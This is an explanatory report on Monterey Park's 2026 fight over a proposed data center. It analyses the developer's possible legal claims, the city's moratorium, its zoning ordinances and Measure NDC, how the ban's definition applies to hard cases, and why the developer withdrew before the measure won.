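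Since *Avco*, the state legislature has given developers ways to secure their rights earlier. Some apply only to housing or to dividing land into lots. The relevant one here is the development agreement, which the legislature authorized in 1979 largely in response to *Avco*. In such an agreement, a city can promise not to apply later rules to a project. The agreement that Monterey Park required could therefore have protected the developer from the ban if it had been signed.

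Already having a permit can decide whether a developer wins. In *Stewart Enterprises v. City of Oakland* (2016), a company had a building permit for a crematorium when the city council, responding to neighbors, passed an emergency ordinance requiring an additional permit. The company won, even though the council had acted within days of the city issuing the building permit.

### Could the city's assurances have bound it?

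The developer could also have cited the assurances that its executive Bryan Marsh said the city gave before the purchase. A person who reasonably relies on an official's promise can sometimes hold the government to it, under a doctrine called estoppel. California courts rarely apply it to land use, because holding the government to an official's mistake would harm the neighbors and the wider public.

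In *Pettitt v. City of Fresno* (1973), city staff told a couple that they could use a property in a residential area for business. The couple bought it, obtained a building permit and converted it into a beauty salon. The city later decided that the use was illegal, and the appeal court refused to hold the city to what its staff had said.

The Monterey Park developer had a weaker case than the couple in Fresno. Calling a project viable is not a promise to approve it, and a careful buyer would have known that Ordinance 2253 required the council's agreement, which no planner could have given on its behalf.

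The assurances might have been more useful in a takings claim, where a court asks what an investor could reasonably have expected. For that, the developer would have needed emails or witnesses to show exactly what officials had said.

### Were the council members too biased to decide?

A city council acts as a legislature when it adopts general land-use rules, and somewhat like a court when it applies existing rules to an application. In the second role, called quasi-adjudicatory, the council must hold a fair hearing and base its decision on evidence, and members who are personally biased must not take part. In the legislative role, members may campaign for a result and change their votes under public pressure.

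This difference is why Berger emphasized that the project needed both a development agreement and a zone change. A development agreement is legislation, and the California Supreme Court held in *Arnel Development Co. v. City of Costa Mesa* (1980) that rezoning is too, even when it affects only a few properties. The developer could therefore have challenged a refusal as arbitrary, but not simply because council members had already made up their minds.

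Pugh anticipated this argument, writing that the project combined legislative and quasi-adjudicatory decisions. The project did also need a conditional use permit, which is a quasi-adjudicatory approval, and a court could have applied stricter standards to that part. But the council was discussing a citywide ban on 4 February, not the permit, and a ban is legislation.

Pugh did not name any biased council members in the letter. He probably meant Jose Sanchez and Mayor Elizabeth Yang, who had both come out against the project in January. At the 4 February meeting a resident thanked them for their written statements against data centers, according to City Council Transcripts. If the project had come to a hearing on its permit, the developer could have asked both to stay out. Earlier cases suggest how a court might have responded:

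- In *City of Fairfield v. Superior Court* (1975), council members had opposed a shopping center before the hearing on its permit. The California Supreme Court said that elected officials have a duty to discuss important public issues with voters, and did not disqualify them.
- In *Nasha v. City of Los Angeles* (2004), a planning commissioner had written an article attacking a housing project shortly before voting on it. The appeal court found an unacceptable probability of bias and overturned the decision.
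- In *Petrovich Development Co. v. City of Sacramento* (2020), a council member had lined up votes against a gas station before the hearing. The court ordered a new hearing without him, though it did not object to his living in the neighborhood.

Yang and Sanchez had mostly expressed opinions about policy, as the Fairfield members had. Pugh's accusation that council members had coordinated with opponents was potentially more serious, because similar conduct decided the Sacramento case, but he gave no details in the letter. Vinh Ngo had met residents at a private home and promised to push for a full environmental study, but he told the council about it in public, and a council member can ask for a study without opposing the project.

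Winning on bias might not have helped the developer, because it would have led only to a new hearing. Thomas Wong already could not take part in decisions on the project, so disqualifying Yang and Sanchez would have left two of the five council members, and a development agreement needed three votes. Courts sometimes let a disqualified official take part when a public body cannot otherwise act, but that would have brought back Yang or Sanchez.

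### Would a ban have taken the developer's property?

The US and California constitutions require the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, even when the owner keeps the land. Pugh said the ban would be such a taking, and this claim put the most money at stake.

A government must usually compensate the owner when a law removes all economically beneficial use of a property. The US Supreme Court established this in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the owner had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state prohibited any permanent home there. Monterey Park's ban has a much smaller effect because it still allows offices, shops, restaurants, research and many other uses in Saturn Park.

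The developer's statements would have made it hard to claim a total loss. Marsh asked the city in March to work with the company on "alternative land uses". After the withdrawal, interim chief executive Chris Maher promised to help find "productive land uses for the property", CoStar News reported.

When a rule leaves the property with some value, courts use a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which New York had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Owners usually lose under this test, in which courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it interferes with reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

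The first factor depends on the value of the land with and without the right to build a data center, and no public appraisal gives either figure. Owners have lost lawsuits even after very large declines in value. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the US Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on an operating brickyard, although its owner said the land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000, or by 92.5%. A similar fall would have left the Saturn Street property worth about $2.9 million. The decision predates the balancing test, but courts still cite it to show how much loss an owner may have to bear.

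The developer could not simply have claimed the profits it expected from the data center, because compensation for a taking is normally based on the property's value. Those profits were also uncertain. A resident who had attended the company's information session told the council in April that the project did not yet have a user, according to *MPK City Council Meeting*.

City planners' support gave the developer some reason for optimism, but the code already required the council's consent when the developer bought the land. An investor can expect the council to consider such a proposal but cannot count on its approval.

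Two facts about the character of the government's action favored the city. The ban applied to every owner in the city, and it gave the public no use of the developer's land. When the council adopted its own bans in April, it also declared data centers a public nuisance and made the ordinances retroactive to 21 June 2023. The nuisance label would have added little protection, because the Supreme Court said in *Lucas* that a government cannot avoid paying just by declaring a use harmful. The retroactive date mattered little in practice to a company without a permit, but it could have helped the developer argue that the council was targeting it, because the date is about six months before the project's first site plan.

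The most useful precedent for the developer was probably *Lockaway Storage v. County of Alameda* (2013). Lockaway bought land for a storage business after county officials confirmed that an existing permit was still valid. Voters then approved a measure restricting development in the area. Officials first said the project could continue but later stopped it. A California appeals court found a temporary taking and upheld an award of about $990,000 for the delay, plus legal fees. The case shows that a city can owe compensation even when voters have approved the restriction. But Lockaway had a permit and had spent money on the project it allowed.

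### Did the moratorium go too far?

Pugh also argued that a long moratorium could be a taking by itself. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe had been unable to build for 32 months. The US Supreme Court refused to treat every such delay as a taking and told lower courts to use the balancing test. But it said that a moratorium of more than a year deserved special skepticism.

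Monterey Park's moratorium was due to last one year, until 21 January 2027. The developer withdrew its application after 69 days. A judge would have been unlikely to award damages for a short delay that began a month after the developer had asked for an indefinite delay.

But the moratorium may have had a different legal problem, which Pugh did not mention in his letter. State law lets cities extend a moratorium to a total of two years while they study new zoning. In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), an appeal court read this law as allowing cities to stop approving applications but not to stop processing them, because reviewing an application does not endanger anyone. Monterey Park's moratorium barred the city from processing pending applications as well as accepting new ones, according to the City of Monterey Park's (2026) notice of the March hearing.

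The developer could have asked a judge to order the city to resume work on its application, including the environmental impact report (EIR). This claim was much smaller than the ones in the letter, and easier to win because it did not require proof of bias or lost value. But winning would have achieved little, because the council could still have refused the project, and its April ban would have made the order moot.

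### Did the council act arbitrarily or unfairly?

Due process protects people from arbitrary government action and from losing property without fair procedures. Both protections apply only when the government takes away something a person has a right to. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court repeated that a person has no protected right to a benefit that officials may grant or refuse at their discretion. The council had that discretion over the data center.

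A case from Los Angeles closely resembles this dispute. In *Las Lomas Land Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (2009), a company wanted to build more than 5,000 homes just outside the city and have the city annex the land. City staff worked on the application for years. After a council member opposed the project, the council told them to stop before finishing the environmental impact report (EIR). The company sued, claiming that the city had violated its rights to due process and equal protection. It lost before trial, and the appeal court agreed that the company had no protected right to the approvals it wanted. The court also held that a city can reject a project without completing an EIR.

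The unions argued that Monterey Park should finish the environmental review before deciding. After *Las Lomas*, the law did not require this, so their argument was political.

Pugh cited the council's change of direction as evidence of arbitrary action. City staff had found in November that the project would cause no significant environmental harm, and two months later the council asked for a draft ban. But staff only advise the council. The developer had also agreed to a full EIR in the meantime, which made it harder to complain that the city no longer relied on the shorter study.

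Public pressure does not make a law arbitrary either. In *City of Cuyahoga Falls v. Buckeye Community Hope Foundation* (2003), opponents of a low-income housing project in Ohio petitioned for a referendum, and the city withheld building permits until the issue was settled. The US Supreme Court rejected the developer's due process claim, even though the city council had already approved the project's site plan.

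The complaint about unfair procedure was weaker still. A city must usually notify an owner and hold a hearing before deciding on that owner's permit, but it has no such constitutional duty to each owner affected by a general law. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to ballot measures in *San Diego Building Contractors Association v. City Council* (1974), a case about a voter-approved 30-foot height limit on San Diego's coast. Monterey Park's developer also spoke at the meetings and sent letters, so it had some of the opportunities it said the city had denied it.

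### Did the city single out one company?

The facts helped the developer most on this point. Its project was the only data center proposed in the city, and the council started work on a ban within two months of residents organizing against it. Planning director Timothy Hou later told the council that the first moratorium covered only Saturn Park, where the project was, and that the council then extended it citywide (*MPK City Council Meeting*). But the notice of the March hearing describes the original moratorium as applying throughout the city.

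A single company can bring an equal protection claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The US Supreme Court allowed her case to proceed. To win such a case, an owner must show that the government intentionally treated others in a similar position better and had no rational reason to.

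It would have been hard for the developer to show that the city treated it worse than similar applicants, because it was the only applicant and the city had not approved a similar data center for anyone else. A council could also have rational reasons for the ban, such as concern about noise and diesel generators near homes or a preference for businesses with more workers in Saturn Park. Courts reviewing a general land use law do not require proof that such concerns are correct.

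Pugh argued that these reasons were a pretext for hostility toward the developer, and that public records and depositions (sworn questioning outside court) would reveal improper motives. But people can oppose a project without having a grudge against its owner. Judges are also reluctant to investigate legislators' motives. In the *Fairfield* case, the California Supreme Court stopped a developer from questioning council members under oath about how they had reached their decision.

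Pugh had a better precedent under California's constitution. Costa Mesa's voters had rezoned Arnel's land and two nearby properties for single-family houses, which blocked Arnel's plan to build apartments for people with moderate incomes. The city won its 1980 case on whether voters could rezone property by initiative, but the dispute then returned to an appeal court. In 1981 that court struck down the rezoning as arbitrary and discriminatory, because its purpose was to stop one development and it ignored the region's need for housing.

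Monterey Park's ban had a similar origin but broader terms. It covers the whole city, not three selected properties, and it also ended permission for data centers in the area covered by the 2023 marketplace specific plan. Southern California's need for housing was central to the Costa Mesa decision, and a comparable regional need for a data center on Saturn Street would be harder to show. At the April meeting, union speakers made almost the opposite objection to Pugh's, complaining that the council was rejecting projects "before they are even proposed". Their complaint illustrates that the ban reaches well beyond one company.

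### The city's counter-threats

Berger warned in his reply that if the developer sued for damages, the city would try to recover its legal costs under section 1038 of the Code of Civil Procedure. In certain damages suits against public bodies, this law allows a judge to make the losing plaintiff pay the defense's costs, including attorney's fees, if the plaintiff sued without reasonable cause or without a good faith belief in the case. The California Supreme Court held in *Kobzoff v. Los Angeles County Harbor/UCLA Medical Center* (1998), which Berger cited, that lacking either one is enough.

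The threat was weaker than it sounded. A plaintiff has reasonable cause if any reasonable lawyer would have thought the case worth bringing, even if it fails. The Costa Mesa decision, for example, gave some support to the developer's argument about being singled out. Section 1038 is also poorly suited to federal constitutional claims, which have their own rules on legal fees. Under those rules, a winning plaintiff usually recovers its fees from the government, but a winning government recovers its own only if the suit was frivolous. California law also lets owners who win takings cases recover their fees, so a lawsuit could have left the city paying both sides' lawyers.

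Berger also warned about California's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit that punishes people for speaking or petitioning on public issues. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss such a suit early. If the suit arises from protected speech or petitioning, the plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. The request normally halts the exchange of evidence, and a defendant who succeeds recovers its legal fees.

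This was a serious obstacle to suing council members over what they had said, but it would have been less useful against a challenge to the ban itself. In *City of Montebello v. Vasquez* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the law protected council members' votes on a trash contract when the city later sued them personally. But the court distinguished such cases from suits that challenge a government's decision, which do not necessarily arise from protected speech. Berger cited *Sipple v. Foundation for National Progress* (1999), in which a political consultant had sued a magazine publisher over an article. That case supports the general principle but has little to do with zoning.

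In March, Berger also said that the council had authorized him to sue the developer if the company sued, Huang reported. He did not say what the city's claims would be. The anti-SLAPP law protects companies too, so a suit that punished the developer for going to court might have faced the same kind of motion.

### Could the threat have worked without a trial?

Even a weak lawsuit can influence a city, because defending against it is expensive. Monterey Park budgeted $100,000 for litigation over the ban. The developer's parent company, HMC Capital, managed $18.7 billion in assets, according to Bisnow.

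Hill County, Texas, gave way to this kind of pressure a few months later. In early May 2026 its officials voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium on building new data centers outside its cities. A federal lawsuit followed, alleging a taking of property and seeking $100 million, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). By 10 June the county had replaced the moratorium with a new approval procedure, according to the law firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). But Texas counties have much less power over land use than California cities do, so Hill County had more reason to fear losing.

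Other developers went to court that summer. Two New Jersey townships faced lawsuits over their bans, one for more than $300 million, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. In Minnesota, a data center owner sued the city of Eagan for $50,000 over a one-year moratorium, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Several companies made federal due process claims similar to Pugh's, arguing that moratoriums had targeted them, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

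The closest comparison is in California's Imperial County, where supervisors approved a plan to combine land for a data center of nearly one million square feet and then imposed a 45-day moratorium. Developer Sebastian Rucci said he would ask a court to block the moratorium because the county had not shown a real emergency (Brennan, 2026, *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center that would be the biggest*). Rucci had obtained one approval before the county changed course, while the Monterey Park developer had none.

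Marsh told the Monterey Park council on 4 March that the company had to "protect our legal rights", and Berger said the city had prepared a "litigation strategy", CALÓ News reported. The council then voted unanimously to put the ban on the ballot.

The developer withdrew its application at the end of March and confirmed that it would not contest the measure, according to CoStar News. At the April hearing, Dave Jones, a resident who had campaigned against the project, credited the company for both decisions. No news outlet has reported a lawsuit by the developer since then, though only a search of state and federal court records could rule out an unreported one.

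## What exactly does the ban prohibit?

Monterey Park prohibits any building, or dedicated space in a building, that houses a large group of networked computers to store and process data for people elsewhere. The ban sets no minimum size or power demand. Businesses can still have server rooms for their own use, because the council wrote an exception into the zoning code. The text that voters approved has no such exception, but most ordinary server rooms probably fall outside its definition.

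### Three layers

City attorney Karl Berger wanted a moratorium, a zoning ban and a ballot measure to back each other up. "I like the belt, suspenders and girdle approach to most things," he said, LAist reported after the 4 March meeting.

The moratorium was quick but temporary, and it only stopped the city from handling applications. The zoning ban had no end date, and the ballot measure would keep a later council from repealing it.

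| Law | Adopted in 2026 | Takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinance 2272 | 21 January | Immediately, for 45 days | Halts data center applications |
| Ordinance 2274 | 4 March | Immediately, until 21 January 2027 | Extends the moratorium |
| Urgency ordinance | 20 April | Immediately | Bans data centers in the zoning code |
| Ordinance 2278 | 6 May | 5 June, under the usual 30-day rule | Makes the same ban by the ordinary procedure |
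| Ordinance 2279 | 6 May | Same day as Measure NDC | Brings the zoning code into line with the measure |
| Measure NDC | 2 June | Ten days after the council certifies the result | Bans data centers in the land use element |

Ordinances 2278 and 2279 make almost the same changes to the code. Ordinance 2278 did not depend on the election, so it would have kept the ban in place if the measure had lost. It also protected the city if a court decided that there had been no real urgency in April. The measure requires the council to adopt whatever zoning the ban needs, and Ordinance 2279 does this. Because the council passed it before the vote, it avoided another round of notices and hearings afterward.

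### The moratorium

Section 65858 of the state Government Code allowed the council to adopt the January moratorium without a public hearing if four-fifths of the council found that approving projects in the meantime would be an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. A moratorium adopted this way lasts 45 days, in this case until 7 March. To extend it, the city had to give notice and hold a hearing, which it did on 4 March. The council then added ten months and 15 days, for a total of one year, according to *Monterey Park, California*.

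Planning director Timothy Hou said the first moratorium applied only to Saturn Park. The web address of the January ordinance, in the City of Monterey Park's announcement, supports this because it includes the words "Moratorium on Saturn Park". The extension covered the whole city.

Even then, data centers remained in the zoning code as a use the council could approve. In April, Hou told the council that its members had been concerned about this in March and had asked for a zoning ban so that nobody could think data centers were still allowed in parts of the city (City Council Transcripts). The moratorium is still useful as a backup, because if a court struck down the bans before 21 January 2027, the city could refuse to process an application until that date.

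### The 4 March meeting

The draft measure that went to the council on 4 March covered only data centers "located on one or more acres of land". Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* still quotes this draft instead of the final text. The threshold probably came from Ordinance 2253, the 2024 law that used one acre to separate data centers from data processing facilities.

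The threshold would have left a large gap in a ban. The land use element's limits would allow a building with about 26,000 square feet of floor space on slightly less than an acre in Saturn Park. If it used as much power per square foot as the Saturn Street project, it would draw about 6 MW. CALÓ News reported that residents questioned the wording at the meeting and that the council had staff remove the threshold before deliberating.

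The draft also exempted data processing facilities on less than an acre if they were "accessory or incidental to another primary use", which would have protected ordinary server rooms. The council removed this exemption too when it closed the gap for small data centers in the final text.

The council then adopted two resolutions, which Yee sent to the county the next day. Resolution 2026-R5 called a special election for 2 June, the day of the statewide primary. Resolution 2026-R6 put the measure on the ballot under the title "Community Act Prohibiting Data Centers".

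The lawyer Douglas Carstens asked for different wording on 5 March. Berger turned down the changes as too late, without describing them, and invited Carstens to comment on the zoning ban in April instead.

The final text shows signs of haste. One clause covers what the council should do if a court strikes down part of the measure. It ends with a reference to "imposition of the tax", although the measure contains no tax. The wording probably came from an older tax measure. The error is harmless, but correcting it would take another election.

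Monterey Park's *Notice of Election* (2026) corrected the city's press release of 5 March, which had described the measure as a change to the municipal code.

### The ballot question

The measure would ban data centers citywide "until ended by voters". According to the ballot question, the ban's purpose is "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health", and it would also "prevent impacts to electricity and water rates".

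State law requires a ballot question to be impartial, but Monterey Park's listed only benefits and didn't mention the tax revenue the city might give up. Its claim about rates was also doubtful, since the Saturn Street project would hardly have changed household bills.

Voters who opposed data centers had to vote yes, which confused some people. Crystal Lee, who canvassed for the measure, told the council in April that residents found the wording hard to follow.

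### The definition

The measure's main rule is short: "All data centers are prohibited throughout the City." Its reach depends on the definition that follows, which has five parts:

| Wording | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "a building, dedicated space within a building, or group of structures" | A single room can be a data center | Nothing important |
| "a large group of networked computer systems" | A few servers in a closet are not enough | How many are "large" |
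| "data storage and processing for off-site and on-site users" | The computers must serve users | Whether they must serve both kinds |
| "remote storage, processing, or distribution of large amounts of data" | The data must be for use somewhere else | How much is "large", and how remote |
| Generators, cooling, batteries and other equipment, which a data center "may also include" | A building can be a data center without them | Nothing important |

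The definition has no threshold for electricity, water, noise or floor area, so the ban covers a silent data center that runs entirely on solar power as well as one with 24 diesel generators. It also applies whether the computers run artificial intelligence or store family photographs.

The phrase "off-site and on-site users" is the weakest part. Read literally, it requires both kinds of users, so a developer could argue that a building with only remote customers is not a data center. That argument would probably fail, because it would exempt the kind of business the council most wanted to ban, and because the measure instructs courts to interpret it broadly.

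The instruction to interpret the measure broadly refers to the "purposes stated in this Proposition", but the text states no purpose beyond the ban itself. The purposes about air, water and health are in the ballot question. A judge could still use those purposes, because California courts often look at ballot materials when a measure is ambiguous.

The word "remote" is the most useful limit on the ban because the measure makes remote use a requirement in defining a data center. City of Monterey Park's *2026 Special Election Information* (2026) weakens this limit by describing data centers as "including" those for remote storage, which makes remote use only an example. If the two conflict, the measure's wording prevails.

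### The exception for server rooms

The council put an exception for server rooms into the three ordinances it took up at a special meeting on 20 April. According to Hou, all three create a category called an "associated data room or server room". The room must be enclosed, and its equipment must serve only the main activity on the same site. Its owner may not use it to process data for other businesses.

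Carrie, the resident and former deputy city attorney, said she had asked for this clarification several times. She also found a gap in the draft. A table elsewhere in the zoning code still listed "data processing facility" as a permitted use in a professional office zone outside Saturn Park. Other residents emailed the council about the same gap that day.

Thomas Wong told the meeting that he could not find a loophole in the ordinances. Hou said the ordinances already overrode the table, but recommended deleting the reference to make this clear. Mayor Elizabeth Yang praised staff for fixing the problem within hours of the first emails. Carrie said she had raised the problem at the previous meeting and in about three emails to the city manager since.

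Carrie also objected that the definition of a server room ends with a provision on where such rooms are allowed, which normally belongs in the rules for each zone. The council did not discuss this point and approved the ordinances with the changes staff had recommended.

The two regular ordinances needed a second vote. The council adopted them on 6 May without discussion, in a single unanimous vote on 19 routine items, according to the minutes in *City Council Meeting, May 6, 2026* (2026).

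### Hard cases

A hospital's server room could meet the measure's definition of a data center if it were large enough, because it is a dedicated space and doctors may use its records from home or another clinic. Under the exception in the ordinances, the room is legal as long as it serves only that hospital. If a hospital chain also used it to store records for its other hospitals, the exception would not apply, because the equipment would no longer serve only the activity on that site.

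Similarly, students and researchers could use a university computing cluster for work on that campus, including when logged in from home, but the university could not rent spare capacity to outside companies. Some universities would not need the exception, because state bodies such as the University of California are generally exempt from city zoning when they use their land for their own purposes.

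A telephone exchange is harder to classify. Modern exchanges contain networked computers that distribute large amounts of data to people elsewhere. The server room exception wouldn't cover an exchange, because its main activity is handling calls and data for outside customers. But an exchange mostly passes data along instead of storing it, and few people would call it a data center. Federal law also bars cities from prohibiting telecommunications services, and the measure requires courts to interpret it consistently with federal law, so a court would probably allow the exchange.

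The ban clearly applies to most colocation suites, where a company rents out space and power for other businesses' servers. Even one floor of an office building can be a "dedicated space", and the exception doesn't cover work for third parties. The owner could best argue that the suite is too small to hold a "large group" of computers, but ten full cabinets can hold about 400 servers, so that argument would work only for a very small suite. Under the March draft, the same suite might have been legal on a small lot but not on a large one.

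A bitcoin mine is the hardest case. Its machines make a huge number of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and a correct guess earns the owner new coins. The machines are noisy and use a lot of electricity, but they handle very little data. The part of a bitcoin transaction record that they repeatedly process is only 80 bytes long. The owner could argue that the machines serve no outside users and do not store or distribute "large amounts of data".

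The city could reply that a mine causes the same problems as other data centers and that the measure calls for a broad interpretation. It has a simpler argument in Saturn Park, where the zoning code prohibits any use it doesn't list, according to the City of Monterey Park's Ordinance 2270. A mine might once have counted as a "data processing facility", but the new ordinances remove that category from the list. Even if a mine was not legally a data center, it would still need to qualify as another listed use, such as light manufacturing or research.

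The exception is most likely to cause trouble with a company that develops AI. Such a company could put its staff and powerful computers in the same building and call the computers incidental to its research. Hou did not mention any limit on the size or electricity use of a server room. The city would have to decide when the computers had become the building's main activity.

### Does the exception fit the measure?

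The council cannot use an ordinance to allow anything the land use element prohibits. The measure also repeals or modifies any city rule that conflicts with it. If the server room exception allowed more than the measure permits, a resident could challenge it in court.

The resident could point out that the measure bans "all" data centers, including dedicated spaces within buildings, and has no exception for accessory uses. The March draft had one, but the council dropped it. That would suggest the council meant the ban to cover server rooms too.

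The city would have the better argument in most cases. A room that stores a company's own files for people in the same building does not provide "remote" storage, so the measure doesn't prohibit it. The March draft never went to voters, so the missing exemption shows little about what they wanted. The council had publicly adopted the exception before the election, and courts try to avoid absurd results, such as making it illegal for a hospital to keep its own records.

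The argument is weaker when many of the users are elsewhere. For example, a bank's main office could run a large server room for customers who use its website. The bank could say the computers support its business at that location, but they would also provide remote storage and processing for thousands of people. The ordinance might allow the room while the measure prohibited it, in which case the measure would prevail. The council could reduce this risk by limiting the size and electricity use of server rooms in the zoning code.

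### What else the ordinances changed

The ordinances also repeal the rules for data center development agreements in Saturn Park and remove data centers from the marketplace specific plan. Without these changes, the zoning code would still have included a process for approving data centers, despite banning them in another chapter.

They also declare data centers a public nuisance, which helps the city enforce the ban. If someone opened one anyway, the city could shut it down with powers similar to those it used under its nuisance rules on a house full of trash. In that case, the city sent notices, held a hearing, obtained a warrant and cleared the yard, and on 6 May the council voted to record the cost against the property.

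The ban does not cover stand-alone battery storage, which power companies use to store electricity for the grid. The measure mentions batteries only as equipment that a data center may have. Many speakers on 20 April asked for a separate ban on battery storage because of the fire risk, and council members asked staff to study it. Vinh Ngo warned that state law might limit what the city could do.

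### Why the ordinances reach back to 2023

All three ordinances are retroactive to 21 June 2023. Hou did not explain the date to the council. It was the third Wednesday of the month, when the council normally meets, so it may be the date of an earlier council decision, most likely the adoption of the 2023 marketplace specific plan.

If so, the purpose was probably to cover the whole period when the city's rules expressly allowed data centers. Nobody could then claim that a project was legal because it began under the 2023 plan or the 2024 ordinance.

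Retroactivity could matter more to an existing business. One resident told the council that Saturn Park already contained some data processing facilities. After a zoning change, California cities usually have to let a lawful business continue, at least for a reasonable time, or compensate its owner. A facility that opened before June 2023 should therefore be safe. The city might try to treat a newer one as illegal from the start, but a court would probably protect an owner who got a permit and built in good faith.

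The measure is not retroactive and does not mention existing facilities. Courts normally assume that a new law applies only to the future unless it clearly says otherwise.

### Why there was no environmental study

The city had to consider the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) because the council sponsored the measure. In *Friends of Sierra Madre v. City of Sierra Madre* (2001), another San Gabriel Valley council asked voters to remove 29 properties from a list of historic landmarks. The voters agreed, but the California Supreme Court held that the council should have complied with CEQA before putting the question on the ballot. CEQA applied because an owner who no longer had to preserve a historic building might demolish it, which would physically change the environment.

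Monterey Park's council gave four reasons why its measure needed no further environmental review. The council found that, because the ban would not lead to any construction, it would not cause a physical change and could not have a significant effect on the environment. It also found that the measure was not a "project" under CEQA. Finally, it relied on the environmental impact report certified in 2019 for the city's land use element, and found that the ban would have no effects beyond those in that report.

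The point about construction is the strongest, because removing protection from a historic building makes it easier to demolish, while banning data centers leaves the land as it is. An opponent could reply that companies would build their data centers elsewhere. In *Muzzy Ranch Co. v. Solano County Airport Land Use Commission* (2007), the California Supreme Court said that restricting development in one place can have environmental effects in another. But the court accepted that the restrictions in that case needed no review, because existing rules already limited housing in the area. Monterey Park had only one proposed data center, and nobody could say where the developer might build instead, so this objection would probably have failed.

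The claim that the measure was not a project adds little, because it relies on the same argument that the ban could not lead to any physical change. The 2019 report is a reasonable backup, since the ban makes the land use element more restrictive than the version the city had studied.

The council gave the same reasons for the regular ordinances in May. Hou's notice, the City of Monterey Park's *Prohibition on Data Centers* (2026), even calls them "this Proposition". The box for a "categorical exemption" is also ticked, although none of the rules the notice cites is one. These mistakes probably don't matter, because opponents normally have only 35 days after a city files such a notice to sue over the lack of environmental review. The county received this one on 8 May, so the deadline was 12 June.

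## Why did the developer withdraw, and how did the city vote?

The developer withdrew because the city, under pressure from residents, had made approval very unlikely. This mostly fits both the company's explanation, which cited the restrictions, and that of the campaigners, who cited the pressure. With the project gone, nobody campaigned formally against Measure NDC, and it won 88% of the vote. Ten days later, the owner agreed to sell the site and a second one nearby for roughly what it had paid.

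### The withdrawal

DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, the property trust that held the Monterey Park land, withdrew in a letter dated 31 March 2026, nearly four weeks after the council put the ban on the ballot and three weeks before the hearing on the zoning ban. HMC Capital backs the trust, which is listed on the Australian stock exchange. Some reports, such as Malone Méndez's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban*, date the withdrawal to April, when the news spread.

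In the letter, which the city posted on its website, the company cited the new restrictions and the coming vote. Christopher reported that it wrote, "These regulations are not conducive for data center development." The company also said it would not fight the ballot measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*.

A week later the trust gave investors a slightly different reason. In DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Withdraws LAX1 Development Application* (2026), it said the city council had advised it that approval for a data center was "uncertain". (LAX1 is the company's name for 1977 Saturn Street, and LAX2 is the second site.) It did not say who gave this advice or when. The moratorium had been extended and a zoning ban was on the way, so approval was less likely than "uncertain" suggests.

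Roxana Farahani, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, said the developer's withdrawal showed that "when neighbors come together, we can win against big corporations", Colorado Boulevard reported. Food & Water Watch, which had organized a joint letter from California groups, also credited the residents.

There is good evidence that residents' pressure led to the restrictions. Vinh Ngo proposed the first moratorium after meeting residents, other council members cited what residents had told them, and the developer agreed that pressure had played this role. Its executive Bryan Marsh complained to the council on 4 March that there had been no "widespread opposition" until late 2025 and that the city had since faced "intense public pressure", according to Christopher.

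Neither the trust's statement to investors nor Colorado Boulevard's report of the campaigners' announcement mentions a state agency. State agencies could have commented on the environmental impact report (EIR), though, and their scrutiny might also have worried the developer.

The company may also have had a financial reason. In May it agreed to sell a Chicago data center for US$750 million to reduce debt and pay for expansion in Sydney, and said it was looking at ways to raise money from the Monterey Park sites, according to W.Media's *DigiCo to sell US assets as it pivots capital to Sydney growth*. A company that wanted cash for Sydney had little reason to spend years on an environmental study and a lawsuit in California. However, it agreed to the Chicago sale after withdrawing from Monterey Park, so the setback there could have contributed to the change in strategy instead of resulting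 from it.

Winning the June vote would not have been enough for the company to go ahead, though Christopher wrote that it had to win or give up on the project. The moratorium would have continued, the council could still have banned data centers by ordinance, and the project would still have needed three votes from a council that had just voted unanimously for a ban. The company therefore lost little by promising not to contest the measure, and the promise helped its relations with a city whose approval it might need for another use of the land.

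### The campaign for Measure NDC

The campaign for the measure continued after the developer withdrew. Je-Show Yang, who managed the Yes on Measure NDC campaign, warned that someone else could still propose a data center. By early April, U.S. Representative Judy Chu and State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez had endorsed the measure, according to Colorado Boulevard.

San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action and No Data Center Monterey Park rallied support. Activists had already set up a mahjong parlor and put on a Chinese lion dance to fill City Hall for council meetings, Christopher reported.

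All five council members, who had started the year with different views on the data center, signed the official argument for the ban, *Vote Yes on Measure* (Yang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). It warned voters about water use, diesel pollution, noise and strain on the power grid. It also said that data centers create few local jobs and are very hard to remove once a city allows them.

Some of these points were stronger than others:

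- **Water:** The council members wrote that data centers "can use millions of gallons of water to keep their computers cool". That is true of many data centers, but the one proposed in Monterey Park would have used almost none for cooling.
- **Pollution:** The warning about "giant backup diesel generators" was better founded. The city's own environmental study had left the generators out of its main table of air pollution.
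- **Money:** The council members acknowledged that data centers "pay some taxes" but did not mention the $5 million a year that the developer had promised.

Nobody formally opposed the measure, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, so voters probably received no official argument against it.

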